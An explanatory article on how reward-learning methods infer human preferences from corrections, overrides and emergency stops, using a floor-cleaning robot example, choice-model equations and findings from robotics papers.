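# How informative human corrections and shutdown signals are as feedback for training AI systems

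## What corrections, overrides and emergency stops are, and how a system learns from them

People who oversee an AI system can intervene by showing it a better way, taking the controls for a while, or shutting it off. An intervention changes what happens at that moment, and it can also serve as training data because it reveals something about what the person wants. Many of the methods for using that information come from robotics and are part of a wider field called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The field exists because designers find it hard to write down in advance what a system should aim for. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the alternative, in which a human defines the objective, and keeps refining it, by reacting to what the system does.

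### A robot that cleans floors

Suppose a cleaning robot has to cross a living room to get back to its charging dock. Carpet covers the middle of the room and someone is sitting in a chair at its edge. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, such as the positions of the robot, the carpet and the person. An *action* is a single move, such as one tile forward. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A trajectory is a *rollout* if the robot itself produced it, or was about to complete it when somebody reacted. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state.

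A *reward function* is a numerical score for behaviour that stands for what the human wants. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use a simple and common form of it, a weighted sum. *Features* are measured properties of the behaviour, and *weights* are the numbers that say how much each property counts. With three features, the robot's reward could be

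$$R = w_{\text{carpet}} \cdot (\text{carpet tiles crossed}) + w_{\text{person}} \cdot (\text{steps close to a person}) + w_{\text{dock}} \cdot (1 \text{ if it docks, otherwise } 0).$$

Suppose the owner's weights are −1 for each carpet tile crossed, −4 for each step close to the person and +10 for reaching the dock. The direct route crosses three carpet tiles and spends two steps close to the person, so it scores −3 − 8 + 10 = −1. A detour behind the chair crosses four carpet tiles but stays away from the person, and scores 6. A longer route along the wall avoids both the carpet and the person and scores 10. Standing still on the bare floor scores 0. The robot does not know these weights, and the owner could hardly state them, but the robot can observe the owner's behaviour.

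### What the human supplies

In a *correction*, a person replaces the robot's trajectory with a better one from the same starting state. For example, the owner sees the robot set off on the direct route and draws the wall route on its map instead. The learner then has two complete trajectories and knows which one the owner prefers.

People often supply less than a whole route. A correction to a robot arm is typically a push, and an algorithm has to fill in the rest. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes one method, which keeps the start and end of the planned motion fixed and bends the path smoothly through the point to which the person moved the arm. Researchers also use the word "correction" differently. Kaufmann and colleagues reserve it for improvements made after the run and call those made during it "interventions", while *Enhancing Goal Inference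 via Correction Timing* (2026) uses "correction" for a human stepping in during execution. The distinction matters in practice because the learner has a record of the robot's own trajectory after a finished run, but can only estimate how the rest would have gone if someone interrupts it.

In an *override* the human takes control and acts in the robot's place for a while, for instance by steering it past the chair with a remote control. The learner gets a stretch of human actions, and gets them in states to which its own policy had led. How much of the record is really the human's is another matter. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) separates a takeover user, who drives from the first disliked moment to the end of the episode, from a partial user, who only nudges. For the partial user the recorded action is a blend:

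$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a^{\text{robot}} + \alpha\,a^{\text{exp}}$$

Here $a^{\text{exp}}$ is the action the user would have chosen, $a^{\text{robot}}$ is the action the robot would have taken, and $\alpha$ is how far the user moves the robot toward their own choice. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the logged action is 70 per cent the robot's own, so a robot that learns from it as if it were the user's choice mostly learns to repeat what it already does.

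An *emergency stop*, or stop for short, halts the run. The human chooses when to halt it but doesn't provide a route, steer the robot or give a reason. The robot may have been about to hit the chair, or the owner may have wanted quiet because the phone rang.

Two other kinds of feedback are useful for contrast. In a *demonstration*, the human performs the task from the start as an example of good behaviour. In a *comparison*, the human says which of two trajectories is better.

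| Human act | What the human supplies | What the learner can set it against |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A trajectory of the human's own | Everything else the human could have done |
| Comparison | A verdict on two shown trajectories | The trajectory that lost |
| Correction | A better trajectory from the same starting state | The robot's rollout |
| Override | A stretch of actions in the robot's place | The actions the policy proposed, if the log keeps them |
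| Emergency stop | A halt | The rest of the run, which never happened |

Jeon and colleagues use the example of a small grid containing a rug, with unknown reward weights for staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching a goal. When the human compares two routes that both end at the goal, the choice rules out any reward on which crossing the rug is good, but leaves the value of the goal open because both routes reach it. A demonstration also shows that the goal cannot be bad, since the human could have walked anywhere and chose to walk there. A correction rules out nearly as much about the rug as the demonstration does, but it leaves the value of the goal open because every corrected path still ends there.

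### Two ways to learn from an intervention

A learner can try to infer the reward behind an intervention, or it can change its policy directly.

The robot infers which weights would make the human's act sensible. Suppose the owner replaces the direct route with the detour behind the chair. The detour crosses one more carpet tile but takes two fewer steps close to the person. Both routes end at the dock, so the dock doesn't affect the comparison. If the owner chose well, two steps near a person must be at least as bad as one tile of carpet. The robot doesn't learn how much worse, but it can use what it has learned to compute a new policy for any room with carpets and people. Jeon and colleagues extend the idea to the off switch. Pressing it "shouldn't just stop the robot right now", since the robot can also infer that whatever it was about to do had a very low reward.

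Kaufmann and colleagues list further advantages of learning a reward before a policy. Engineers can test the learned reward by itself, and the system can use it to score runs that no human has watched.

To learn this way, the system has to assume which options the person was choosing among, and Jeon and colleagues point out that a wrong assumption can make the inferred reward worse. It also needs features that cover what the person cares about. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* cites earlier work on corrections about things the robot can't represent, which mislead it if it takes them at face value. If the owner steers the robot around a glass vase, but the robot measures only carpet, people and the dock, it will wrongly attribute the correction to one of those three.

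Changing the policy directly avoids this reasoning about motives. In the simplest version, the learner records what the human did in each state during an override and trains the policy to do the same. Overrides start where the robot's own policy went wrong, so they can show it how to recover. Ordinary demonstrations lack these recoveries because a competent person never gets the robot wedged against a chair leg, and so never shows how to free it.

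*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several robot systems that learn from human takeovers. Sirius uses takeovers as examples to imitate. It also treats them as evidence of how much the human trusts the robot, and reweights the collected experience accordingly. HIL-SERL stores the human's actions with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience, then applies reinforcement learning to all of the data. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a method that gets more information from each takeover. The operator sees a preview of the robot's planned motion in the workspace and can take over before the error happens. The method then pairs the plan that the robot never executed with what the human did from the same physical state over the same length of time. This override is close to a correction because it includes both a rejected option and an accepted one.

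Copying assumes that the human's actions are worth copying. *Q-OIL* (2026) tested this with eight people familiar with robot teleoperation, each of whom supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The human's action scored higher than the robot's on a reference measure of action quality in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. People also tended to step in when the robot stalled, and every participant's interventions were less efficient than their demonstrations, relative to the shortest way of doing the task. A simulator study of eight people cannot establish the rate for other tasks, but it does give reason not to treat an override as expert instruction. *Q-OIL* concludes that such corrections should be used as soft guidance.

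The other direct method uses only the fact that the human intervened, not what they did. RLIF, another system that *UniIntervene++* covers, gives the policy a negative reward when an intervention begins, so the policy learns to avoid situations that lead to one. Clumsy human control is less of a problem here because the policy doesn't copy it. Although the penalty is technically a reward, it only marks a moment as bad, without identifying what was bad about it or estimating what the person values.

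An override shows that the human stepped in and what the human then did, but a training method can easily use only one of these. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a project in which people took over when an agent failed. The researchers trained on the human behaviour that followed but did not use the takeover itself as feedback. A stop shows only that the human stepped in. The learner has no human action to copy, so it can either infer a reward from the stop or learn to avoid whatever gets stopped.

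### Protecting now and teaching for later

The law mostly treats stops as a way to prevent harm rather than as feedback for training. The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, provides that the people overseeing a high-risk system can override its output or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar means. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article has no provision on what the system should learn from the interruption. The EU's machinery rules, as published on EUR-Lex, are narrower for autonomous mobile machines. The remote supervisory function may only allow a person to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. A log of these commands would give a developer little to train on apart from halts and restarts.

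The stop fully protects the person if the robot halts before it reaches their feet, whatever the reason for the stop.

The same stop can teach the robot almost nothing. Suppose the owner halts the robot on the bare floor, just before the carpet, with the whole direct route still ahead: three carpet tiles, two steps near the person, then the dock. The robot can conclude that the owner considers this route as a whole worse than standing still. An owner who hates the robot crossing carpet but does not mind it coming close, with weights of −4 per carpet tile, 0 per step near the person and +10 for the dock, would have pressed the button, since the route scores −2. So would an owner who does not care about the carpet but strongly dislikes being approached, with weights of 0, −6 and +10, because the route also scores −2. A single correction would distinguish between these two owners. If the owner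 sends the robot on the detour behind the chair, which crosses four carpet tiles, the robot can rule out the carpet-hater, for whom the detour is worse than the direct route.

Kaufmann and colleagues therefore class emergency stops as supplementary feedback, which can add to a richer signal but is not enough by itself for learning a reward. They also cite a robot that learned to navigate from such stops, so stops can still partly train a policy.

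Preventing harm and teaching the system also call for different behavior from the human. Someone guarding against harm should press stop early, on suspicion alone, because a needless halt wastes only a few seconds, but that halt gives the learner a false label. A correction can also teach without preventing harm. If the owner redraws a robot's route in the evening, after it has bumped into a guest, the new route may teach the robot very well but comes too late to protect the guest.

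How much a system can learn from an intervention depends on what is recorded. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other physical systems, argues that pulling a robot back from danger and showing it how to recover a task are different learning signals, and that a log has to record the purpose of each intervention. The log also has to record the motion the policy proposed separately from the motion the machine carried out. A stop button that cuts the power before the robot has saved its plan protects just as well, but it erases the only thing a learner could have compared with the halt.

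*Physical AI* also notes that a fall in the number of interventions does not necessarily mean that the system is improving, because failures may be rising at the same time. The total number of interventions is no better a guide to improvement. Larian and colleagues simulated feedback in a small grid and increased the number of randomly drawn queries from one to twenty. For both stops and corrections, the range of weights that still fitted the feedback shrank slowly at first and then hardly at all. Similarly, if an owner stops the cleaning robot a hundred times at the edge of the same carpet, every stop keeps the carpet clean, but the last ninety may teach the system little that it did not learn from the first ten.

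## Reading a correction or a stop as evidence about the reward

A person who halts a robot gives no reason, so a learner needs a rule for inferring what the person values from the halt. Jeon and colleagues propose one that covers stops, corrections, demonstrations and several other kinds of feedback. It treats each act as a *reward-rational choice*, meaning that the person had several options and tended to pick the one whose consequences score highest on the reward they have in mind. Working through a small case by hand shows that much of what the learner concludes depends on what the engineer assumed about the options.

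### The reward-rational choice model

The engineer starts with the *choice set*, written $\mathcal{C}$, which lists the options the human could have taken. In a comparison, the choice set is explicit because the human sees two trajectories and picks one. For most other feedback, it is implicit. When someone presses a stop button, the choice set has two options, "off" and "do nothing". If someone corrects a robot arm by pushing it, the set contains every possible push, of any distance and in any direction. Jeon and colleagues note that an implicit set lets the human choose among far more options than anyone could show on a screen, though the engineer has to guess which options it contains.

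Rewards are defined on trajectories, and a button press is not a trajectory, so the *grounding*, written $\psi$, assigns each option the trajectory it stands for. "Do nothing" stands for the rollout $\xi_R$, the trajectory the robot was about to complete. "Off" stands for what the robot did up to the halt, followed by staying in place for the remaining time. A push stands for the rollout bent smoothly through the new point. Jeon and colleagues adapt the grounding of "off" from the off-switch game, an earlier model in which the robot has a single action to take and does nothing if switched off.

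The model then gives the probability of each choice:

$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta \, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

Here $c^*$ is the option the human picked, $r$ is the reward function and $\beta$ is the *rationality parameter*, which measures how reliably the human picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$, every option is equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the probability that the human picks the best option approaches 1. Doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every reward weight, so a value of $\beta$ can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the reward.

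Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for the exponential form. Suppose people settle for good-enough options, so that their reward falls short of the best available by $\epsilon$ on average. Of the many probability distributions that fit this description, the exponential rule has the highest entropy, meaning it adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger $\epsilon$ corresponds to a smaller $\beta$.

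The learner can now run the rule backwards with Bayes' theorem:

$$P(r \mid c^*) \propto P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) \, P(r)$$

A Bayesian learner starts with a degree of belief $P(r)$ in each candidate reward function. It multiplies each belief by the probability that a human with that reward would have acted as this one did, then rescales the beliefs to add up to one. If there are several pieces of feedback, it multiplies by one such probability for each piece. This assumes that the pieces are independent once the reward is fixed. The assumption fails when the human can choose whether to stop the robot or correct it, because that choice is also evidence about the reward.

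### A stop after three carpet steps

The cleaning robot is again about to take the direct route to its dock. The route takes six steps, crossing the carpet and then passing the person in the chair before reaching the dock. The owner now cares less about docking, so reaching the dock counts 6 instead of 10, while a carpet step still counts −1 and a step near a person still counts −4. The owner presses stop after the three carpet steps.

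| Trajectory | Carpet steps | Steps near a person | Goal reached | Score under the owner's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned direct route | 3 | 2 | 1 | −5 |
| Detour behind the chair | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Route along the wall | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Halted, and standing still counts for nothing | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Halted, and still collecting carpet steps | 6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

With two options in the choice set, the probability of a stop is

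$$P(\text{off} \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(\xi_{\text{halted}}))}{\exp(\beta \, r(\xi_{\text{halted}})) + \exp(\beta \, r(\xi_R))}$$

Assume for now that standing still earns zero reward. The halted run scores −3 and the planned route −5, so at $\beta = 1$ this owner presses the button with probability 0.88. An owner with the same weights who doesn't mind being approached would score the planned route 3 and the halt still −3, and so would press with a probability of only about 0.002. If a learner starts with equal probability on these two owners and the button is pressed, it then assigns 99.7 per cent probability to the one who minds.

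At $\beta = 0.1$, which describes a much less reliable human, the same stop raises that belief only from 50 to 61 per cent. The right value of $\beta$ is rarely known, and Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that setting it too high does more damage than setting it too low.

The stop does not change the estimate of the carpet weight, because the halted run and the planned route both include the same three carpet steps, which cancel when the two are compared. An owner who loves having the robot on the carpet would be just as likely to press the button as one who hates it. Although the robot was on the carpet when the owner stopped it, under this reading the stop is evidence only about the person and the dock ahead.

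### Constraints and the feasible region

Dividing the top and bottom of the choice rule by the top gives

$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{c \neq c^*} \exp\big(\beta \, [\, r(\psi(c)) - r(\psi(c^*)) \,]\big)}$$

If another option had a higher reward than the one the human picked, its bracket is positive and its term grows without limit as $\beta$ rises, so the probability of the human's choice falls to zero. A learner that treats the human as perfectly reliable can therefore discard every reward function that ranks another option higher, and keep only those that satisfy $r(\psi(c^*)) \geq r(\psi(c))$ for every option $c$.

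When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each of these conditions is a linear inequality on the weights, or *constraint*. Larian and colleagues write it as

$$w \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi^+) - \Phi(\xi^-)\big) \geq 0$$

where $\Phi$ adds up the features along a trajectory, $\xi^+$ is the trajectory the human preferred and $\xi^-$ the one they rejected. For the stop on the carpet the difference is $(3,0,0) - (3,2,1) = (0,-2,-1)$, which gives

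$$2\,w_{\text{person}} + w_{\text{goal}} \leq 0$$

This means the owner would rather the robot fail to dock than take two steps near a person. The true weights satisfy this, since $2 \times (-4) + 6 = -2$.

The *feasible region* is the set of weights that satisfy every constraint so far, and its volume measures the remaining ambiguity. Larian and colleagues count only weight vectors of length 1 or less. Without this limit the volume would be infinite, because multiplying weights by ten doesn't change which constraints they satisfy. The limit doesn't exclude the owner's preferences, because scaling the owner's weights down to about (−0.14, −0.55, 0.82) leaves the ranking of every pair of routes unchanged.

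With three features, the permitted vectors fill a ball, and each constraint rules out the half on one side of a plane through the centre. Two constraints together leave a fraction $(180° - \theta)/360°$ of the ball, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two difference vectors. Suppose the next day the owner corrects the direct route to the one along the wall. The difference vector is $(-3,-2,0)$, which is at about 60 degrees to the vector from the stop, so the two constraints leave about a third of the ball.

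### What the halted robot goes on doing

The engineer could have chosen not to assume that standing still counts for nothing. In Jeon and colleagues' grounding, the robot stays where it halted for the rest of the run, and how that affects the reward depends on how the engineer defined the features. A parked robot adds nothing to the carpet feature if that feature counts new tiles crossed. But if it counts time spent on the carpet, perhaps because the robot's wet brushes soak the pile, the robot adds three more carpet steps before the run ends, and the halted trajectory has features (6, 0, 0).

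The constraint from the stop then becomes

$$3\,w_{\text{carpet}} - 2\,w_{\text{person}} - w_{\text{goal}} \geq 0$$

For the true weights, the left side is $-3 + 8 - 6 = -1$, so they violate the constraint. Under these weights, the owner should have let the robot finish, because finishing scores −5 and stopping scores −6. A learner that uses hard constraints therefore discards the true weights, and no later feedback can restore them.

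A learner with $\beta = 1$ makes the same mistake less drastically. Suppose it starts out thinking the real owner is as likely as one who enjoys having the robot on the carpet, with a carpet weight of +1 and the other weights unchanged. The real owner presses stop with probability 0.27 and the other with probability 0.99. After the owner stops the robot on the carpet, the learner is 79 per cent confident that the owner likes having it there. If standing still counts for nothing, the same button press leaves the two hypotheses equally likely. The grounding is an assumption about the human and the machine, and here it determines whether the learner treats the stop as evidence that the owner likes the robot on the carpet or as no evidence about the carpet at all.

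A learner cannot detect this mistake from the volume of the feasible region. Combining the mistaken constraint with the correction to the wall route leaves only 19 per cent of the ball, compared with 33 per cent under the grounding that fits the owner. Someone who tracked volume alone would conclude that the mistaken learner was better taught, even though the true weights lie outside its region.

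The same paper can use both groundings. Larian and colleagues define the halted trajectory as one that stays in place. Their main argument compares the part before the halt with the continuation, so only what would come after the halt matters. In their appendix, the halted robot keeps collecting the features of its last step forever, at a discount, while a run that finishes collects nothing after its end. With a discount factor of 0.9, where each step counts for nine-tenths of the one before, a robot halted after three carpet steps would collect the equivalent of 7.29 more carpet steps. Their proof about which features a stop can bear on holds under both versions, but the lesson from the floor robot depends on which version is used.

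The model allows a more realistic grounding, because Jeon and colleagues let an option stand for a probability distribution over trajectories. If the owner fetches the halted robot at once half the time and otherwise leaves it on the carpet, the halt has an expected score of −4.5. That beats −5, so the true weights remain consistent with the halt. This holds as long as the owner leaves the robot parked no more than two-thirds of the time. An engineer who is unsure of such figures can run the update under each plausible grounding and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, asking the owner for a correction avoids the difficulty, since comparing two complete routes requires no assumption about what a halted robot is doing.

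### When the moment of the stop is the choice

So far the owner has faced one question at one moment: halt or carry on. Ghosal and colleagues model a stop differently. In their version the human sees the whole planned trajectory and picks the step at which it should end:

$$P(t \mid \xi, r, \beta) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(\xi_{0:t}))}{\sum_{k=0}^{T} \exp(\beta \, r(\xi_{0:k}))}$$

The trajectory up to the chosen step is $\xi_{0:t}$, and $T$ is the last step of the plan. The run ends at the stop, so no reward accrues afterwards. The options the human rejected now include every earlier and later stopping point.

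This again changes what can be inferred from the stop. For the real owner, ending the direct route after one, two, three, four, five or six steps scores −1, −2, −3, −7, −11 and −5, so the best choice is to end it after the first step. At $\beta = 1$ the owner would wait until the third step with a probability of only 9 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for an owner who didn't care about the carpet. If the owner were perfectly reliable, a stop at the third step would imply that $w_{\text{carpet}} \geq 0$. The stop is again inconsistent with the true weights, even though standing still carries no penalty, because the owner could have spared the carpet but let the robot cross three tiles of it.

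That inference is fair if the owner saw the plan beforehand and chose its end point. Someone watching a live robot may have stopped it at the third step because it only then turned towards the chair. The delay then reflects when the danger became visible, and a learner that treats it as a preference will wrongly conclude that the carpet doesn't matter. Which model to use depends on what the interface showed the human and when.

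Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, a method for learning one reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, do without a halted trajectory altogether. They picture a supervisor who loses patience. For each action the robot takes, the learner computes $\Delta$, the amount by which that action was worse than the best one available in the same state. The chance of a stop at step $\tau$, given that none has come yet, rises with the accumulated total:

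$$h(\tau) = 1 - \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \rho^{\,\tau - t} \Delta_t\Big)$$

A larger $\lambda$ describes a less forgiving supervisor, and $\rho$, which is at most 1, sets how quickly the influence of old mistakes fades. The probability of a first stop at step $\tau$ is $h(\tau)$ multiplied by the probability of no stop at any earlier step.

If each carpet step was one point worse than the robot's best available move, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\rho = 1$, the chance of a stop is 10 per cent at the first step, 18 per cent at the second and 26 per cent at the third. The probability that the first stop comes at the third step is then 19 per cent. It would be zero if the owner considered those three steps as good as any others. So this learner concludes that crossing the carpet was a mistake, which in this case is what the owner thinks.

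Baur and colleagues' model would give the same result if the owner had pressed the button only to keep the robot away from the chair, because it attributes a stop entirely to what the robot has already done. The halt-or-carry-on model attributes the stop entirely to what the robot was about to do, since the past is the same for both options and cancels out. People presumably stop robots for both reasons. Baur and colleagues tested their method only on simulated feedback, so their results cannot show how often people stop a robot because they have lost patience with what it has done, or because they foresee what it will do next.

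### A correction against the rollout, or against every other nudge

Corrections raise a similar problem about what the human turned down. Larian and colleagues set the corrected trajectory against the rollout and nothing else:

$$P(\xi_{\text{corr}} \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(\xi_{\text{corr}}))}{\exp(\beta \, r(\xi_{\text{corr}})) + \exp(\beta \, r(\xi_R))}$$

Jeon and colleagues include this version under the name "improvement". For a physical correction, they also describe a more demanding one, in which the human picked the best of all possible nudges. If $\Delta q$ is the nudge the human gave and $\Delta q'$ runs over every nudge they could have given,

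$$P(\Delta q \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(\psi(\Delta q)))}{\sum_{\Delta q'} \exp(\beta \, r(\psi(\Delta q')))}$$

A learner can compute the comparison with the rollout directly, since it has only two terms. The sum over nudges usually needs an approximation, but it gives the learner a constraint for every alternative instead of just one.

Suppose the owner changes the direct route to the one along the wall. If the correction shows only that the owner prefers the wall route to the direct one, the learner can infer $3\,w_{\text{carpet}} + 2\,w_{\text{person}} \leq 0$. An owner with a carpet weight of +1 and a person weight of −4 still fits, because avoiding the chair more than makes up for the lost carpet. If the correction shows that the owner prefers the wall route to every other route they could have drawn, those routes include the detour behind the chair, which crosses four carpet tiles.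 Both routes reach the dock, so the learner can also infer $w_{\text{carpet}} \leq 0$ and rule out this owner, who likes carpet.

Now suppose the owner is thinking only of the person in the chair and draws the detour. If the learner compares the detour only with the rollout, it again infers only that $w_{\text{carpet}} \geq 2\,w_{\text{person}}$, which is true of the owner. If the learner instead assumes that the owner chose the best of all nudges, it infers that the detour was at least as good as the wall route. Four carpet steps must then be worth at least as much as none, so the learner concludes that the owner doesn't mind the carpet. This conclusion is false, even though the detour was a real improvement, because the assumed choice set included the wall route, which the owner never considered.

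Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper notices only the expensive packet of peanuts, which has flashy wrapping, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper packet, which holds more peanuts, infers that the shopper likes flashy wrapping and high prices. To measure the effect of such errors, they simulated people giving demonstrations in four grid worlds containing lava, and varied the robot's beliefs about which demonstrations those people could have given. They compared the reward the robot earned with what it would have earned if it had known the true options.

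The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so a wrong choice set often makes no difference to what the robot does, but the losses were sometimes severe. The mean loss reached 2.06 when the human couldn't give the best demonstration and also had options the robot didn't know about. Either condition alone gave a mean of 0.23 or less. In the worst cases, the human had picked the least bad of several poor routes, and every other route the robot considered was better, so the robot inferred that the human wanted long trips through lava. In a separate test, the simulated human considered only routes that end at the goal, as the owner of a cleaning robot might. The robot again inferred the wrong reward because it assumed the human had rejected a lava-free route that ended elsewhere.

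These experiments used demonstrations and simulated people, but the same mechanism applies to a nudge. The safer default is to read a correction as better than the rollout, since the rollout is the one alternative the human almost certainly noticed. Other routes belong in the choice set if the interface displayed them. For example, if an app shows the owner the detour and the wall route side by side, an owner who picks one has also rejected the other.

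### Runs that nobody stopped

Choosing not to press the stop button is also evidence about the reward. If the owner watches the robot cross the carpet, sees where it is heading and doesn't press the button, the learner can infer that carrying on was at least as good as stopping there. This reverses the stop constraint, giving $2\,w_{\text{person}} + w_{\text{goal}} \geq 0$. Logging only the stops discards this information.

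Counting these silences also makes the halt-or-carry-on model agree with Ghosal and colleagues' model. The owner stopped the robot after the third carpet step but not after the first, when the rest of the route still held two carpet steps, two steps near the person and the dock. If standing still earns zero reward, the silence after the first step means $2\,w_{\text{carpet}} + 2\,w_{\text{person}} + w_{\text{goal}} \geq 0$. The later stop means $2\,w_{\text{person}} + w_{\text{goal}} \leq 0$. Both can hold only if $w_{\text{carpet}} \geq 0$, as the choice of stopping time also implied. The halt-or-carry-on model kept the true weights earlier only because it ignored the steps before the button press.

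Baur and colleagues include silence in their model from the outset, multiplying the likelihood by $1 - h$ for each step without a stop. They treat a run that ends with no stop as *right-censored*, a term from survival statistics, because the learner knows only that the supervisor's patience lasted at least as long as the run.

All of this depends on the human having watched. If the owner was in the kitchen, the choice set had only one option. The choice rule gives that option probability 1 whatever the reward, so the learner should not update its beliefs. A learner that wrongly assumes the owner was watching will update them anyway. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to the real owner and one who doesn't mind being approached, with $\beta = 1$ and a reward of zero for standing still. After one complete run without a stop, it will be 89 per cent confident that the owner doesn't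 mind.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot err towards assuming a large choice set. If the set covers everything the human considered, it normally includes something worse than what they chose, which keeps the robot from learning the exact opposite of the truth. This protection requires the human to have had at least two options, but an absent owner could only do nothing. Whenever stopping the robot would have been better, "do nothing" is the worst option in the robot's assumed set, and the robot updates directly away from the truth.

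Where the log doesn't record who was paying attention, the engineer can put in an estimate. If $q$ is the probability that the human was watching,

$$P(\text{no stop} \mid r) = (1 - q) + q \, P(\text{do nothing} \mid r)$$

At $q = 0.5$, the unstopped run lowers the learner's belief in the real owner from 50 to 36 per cent. If the learner fully trusted the silence, its belief would fall to 11 per cent. Stops need no such adjustment as long as attention doesn't depend on the reward, because $q$ then multiplies the probability of a button press equally under every reward function and cancels when the learner rescales its beliefs.

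## How the starting state and the trajectory limit what can be learned

Each constraint comes from subtracting one trajectory's feature totals from another's, so anything the two share cancels out. A correction shares its starting state with the rollout it replaces, and a halted run shares every step up to the halt with the run that would have continued. Even a perfectly reliable human cannot restore the information lost in the subtraction.

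### What cancels in a correction

Take the owner whose weights are −1 for a carpet step, −4 for a step near a person and 6 for reaching the dock. The robot plans the direct route, with features (3, 2, 1), and the owner redraws it as a route along the far side of the carpet, with features (5, 0, 1). The difference is

$$(5,0,1) - (3,2,1) = (2,-2,0)$$

which gives $w_{\text{carpet}} \geq w_{\text{person}}$. The learner now knows that a step near the person is at least as bad as a carpet step. It knows nothing new about the goal, because both routes reach the dock. An owner who values docking at 600 could have drawn the same correction, and so could one who values it at −600. A thousand more corrections won't help if every route in them ends at the dock.

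Corrections can provide information about the goal's weight if the interface lets the owner change where the robot ends up. Suppose the robot plans to wander on the bare floor and the owner sends it along the wall to the dock instead. The difference in features is then (0, 0, 1), so $w_{\text{goal}} \geq 0$. A push on a robot arm can't provide this constraint under the grounding that Jeon and colleagues use, because that grounding fixes the start and end of the motion.

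Sometimes the building's layout causes the cancellation. Suppose the robot starts in a bedroom whose only exit is a narrow hall with four tiles of antique rug, and a fourth feature counts the rug tiles crossed. Every route to the dock crosses all four tiles once, so the difference in rug tiles between any two such routes is 4 − 4 = 0. Corrections among those routes can't be used to learn how much crossing the rug matters to the human. Comparing a docking route with staying in the bedroom doesn't isolate the rug's effect either, because that comparison combines it with the effects of reaching the dock and everything in between.

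Discounting makes this result approximate. If later steps count for less, a tile that both routes cross cancels exactly only if both reach it at the same step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a tile reached at step 4 has a weight of 0.66, and the same tile reached at step 6 has a weight of 0.53. A correction from the shorter route to the longer one then looks like slight evidence against the tile, as if the owner had wanted to delay crossing it. The owner probably didn't want that, so when the learned weight changes for a feature that every route shares, the discount is a likely cause.

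A correction made during a run loses more information, because it begins in the state where the human stepped in and everything the robot did before then belongs to both versions. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, therefore compares the corrected path only with the continuation it replaced, and uses the timing of the correction to learn about the earlier steps. One timing rule assumes that the robot's behaviour looked steadily worse to the person until they intervened. Another assumes that it first improved and then got worse. On 876 corrections from 120 people, comparisons with the replaced continuation were particularly good for inferring the person's goal, while the timing rules did well at predicting corrections. The timing can therefore provide some information about the shared steps, but only under an assumption about what makes people intervene.

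Corrections to a robot's motion can't reveal a preference about something the motion doesn't affect. "Keep the cup away from the laptop" concerns two objects on a table, and the distance between them is the same whichever way the arm moves. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person move the objects, so the edit can only be about the object that moved. They tested this on a table where the robot should avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. When trained on corrections to the robot's motion, none of their models identified the laptop as the object to avoid. One model learned something close to the true preference from edits that moved the laptop, while others penalized too wide an area. The researchers generated the edits themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary users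 would make them.

### What a stop compares

For a stop, write $\phi_\tau$ for the features of the robot's step at time $\tau$, $T$ for the last step of the plan and $\gamma$ for the discount factor. Suppose the human halts the run after step $t$, and use the grounding from the appendix of Larian and colleagues, in which the halted robot goes on collecting the features of its last step. The two totals are

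$$\Phi(\xi) = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T} \gamma^\tau \phi_\tau, \qquad \Phi(\xi_{\text{halted}}) = \sum_{\tau=0}^{t} \gamma^\tau \phi_\tau + \sum_{\tau=t+1}^{\infty} \gamma^\tau \phi_t$$

The steps up to $t$ appear in both and cancel. The endless sum over the parked robot adds up to $\gamma^{t+1}/(1-\gamma)$ times $\phi_t$, which leaves

$$\Phi(\xi_{\text{halted}}) - \Phi(\xi) = \frac{\gamma^{t+1}}{1-\gamma}\,\phi_t \; - \sum_{\tau=t+1}^{T} \gamma^\tau \phi_\tau$$

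Every term on the right is a scaled copy of a feature vector from this one run, so the difference lies in the *span* of that run's feature vectors, which is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding them. This proves the lemma that Larian and colleagues call *trajectory-local*. If standing still earns no reward, the first term disappears and the proof still holds.

An engineer can use the lemma to identify which weights a stop does not constrain. Suppose the robot also has a feature for steps near a glass vase, and the direct route does not pass near it. Stopping the robot on the direct route, at any moment and any number of times, places no limit on the vase feature's weight. Comparing the direct route with one that passes the vase could limit that weight, because the feature would contribute to only one route's total.

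But for many routes, the lemma excludes nothing. The direct route contains carpet steps, steps near the person and a docking step, which together span the whole space of three weights. The same is true of any route that touches both colours in the two-colour grid that Larian and colleagues use for their plots. In these cases, a stop provides little information because of the alternative used in the comparison.

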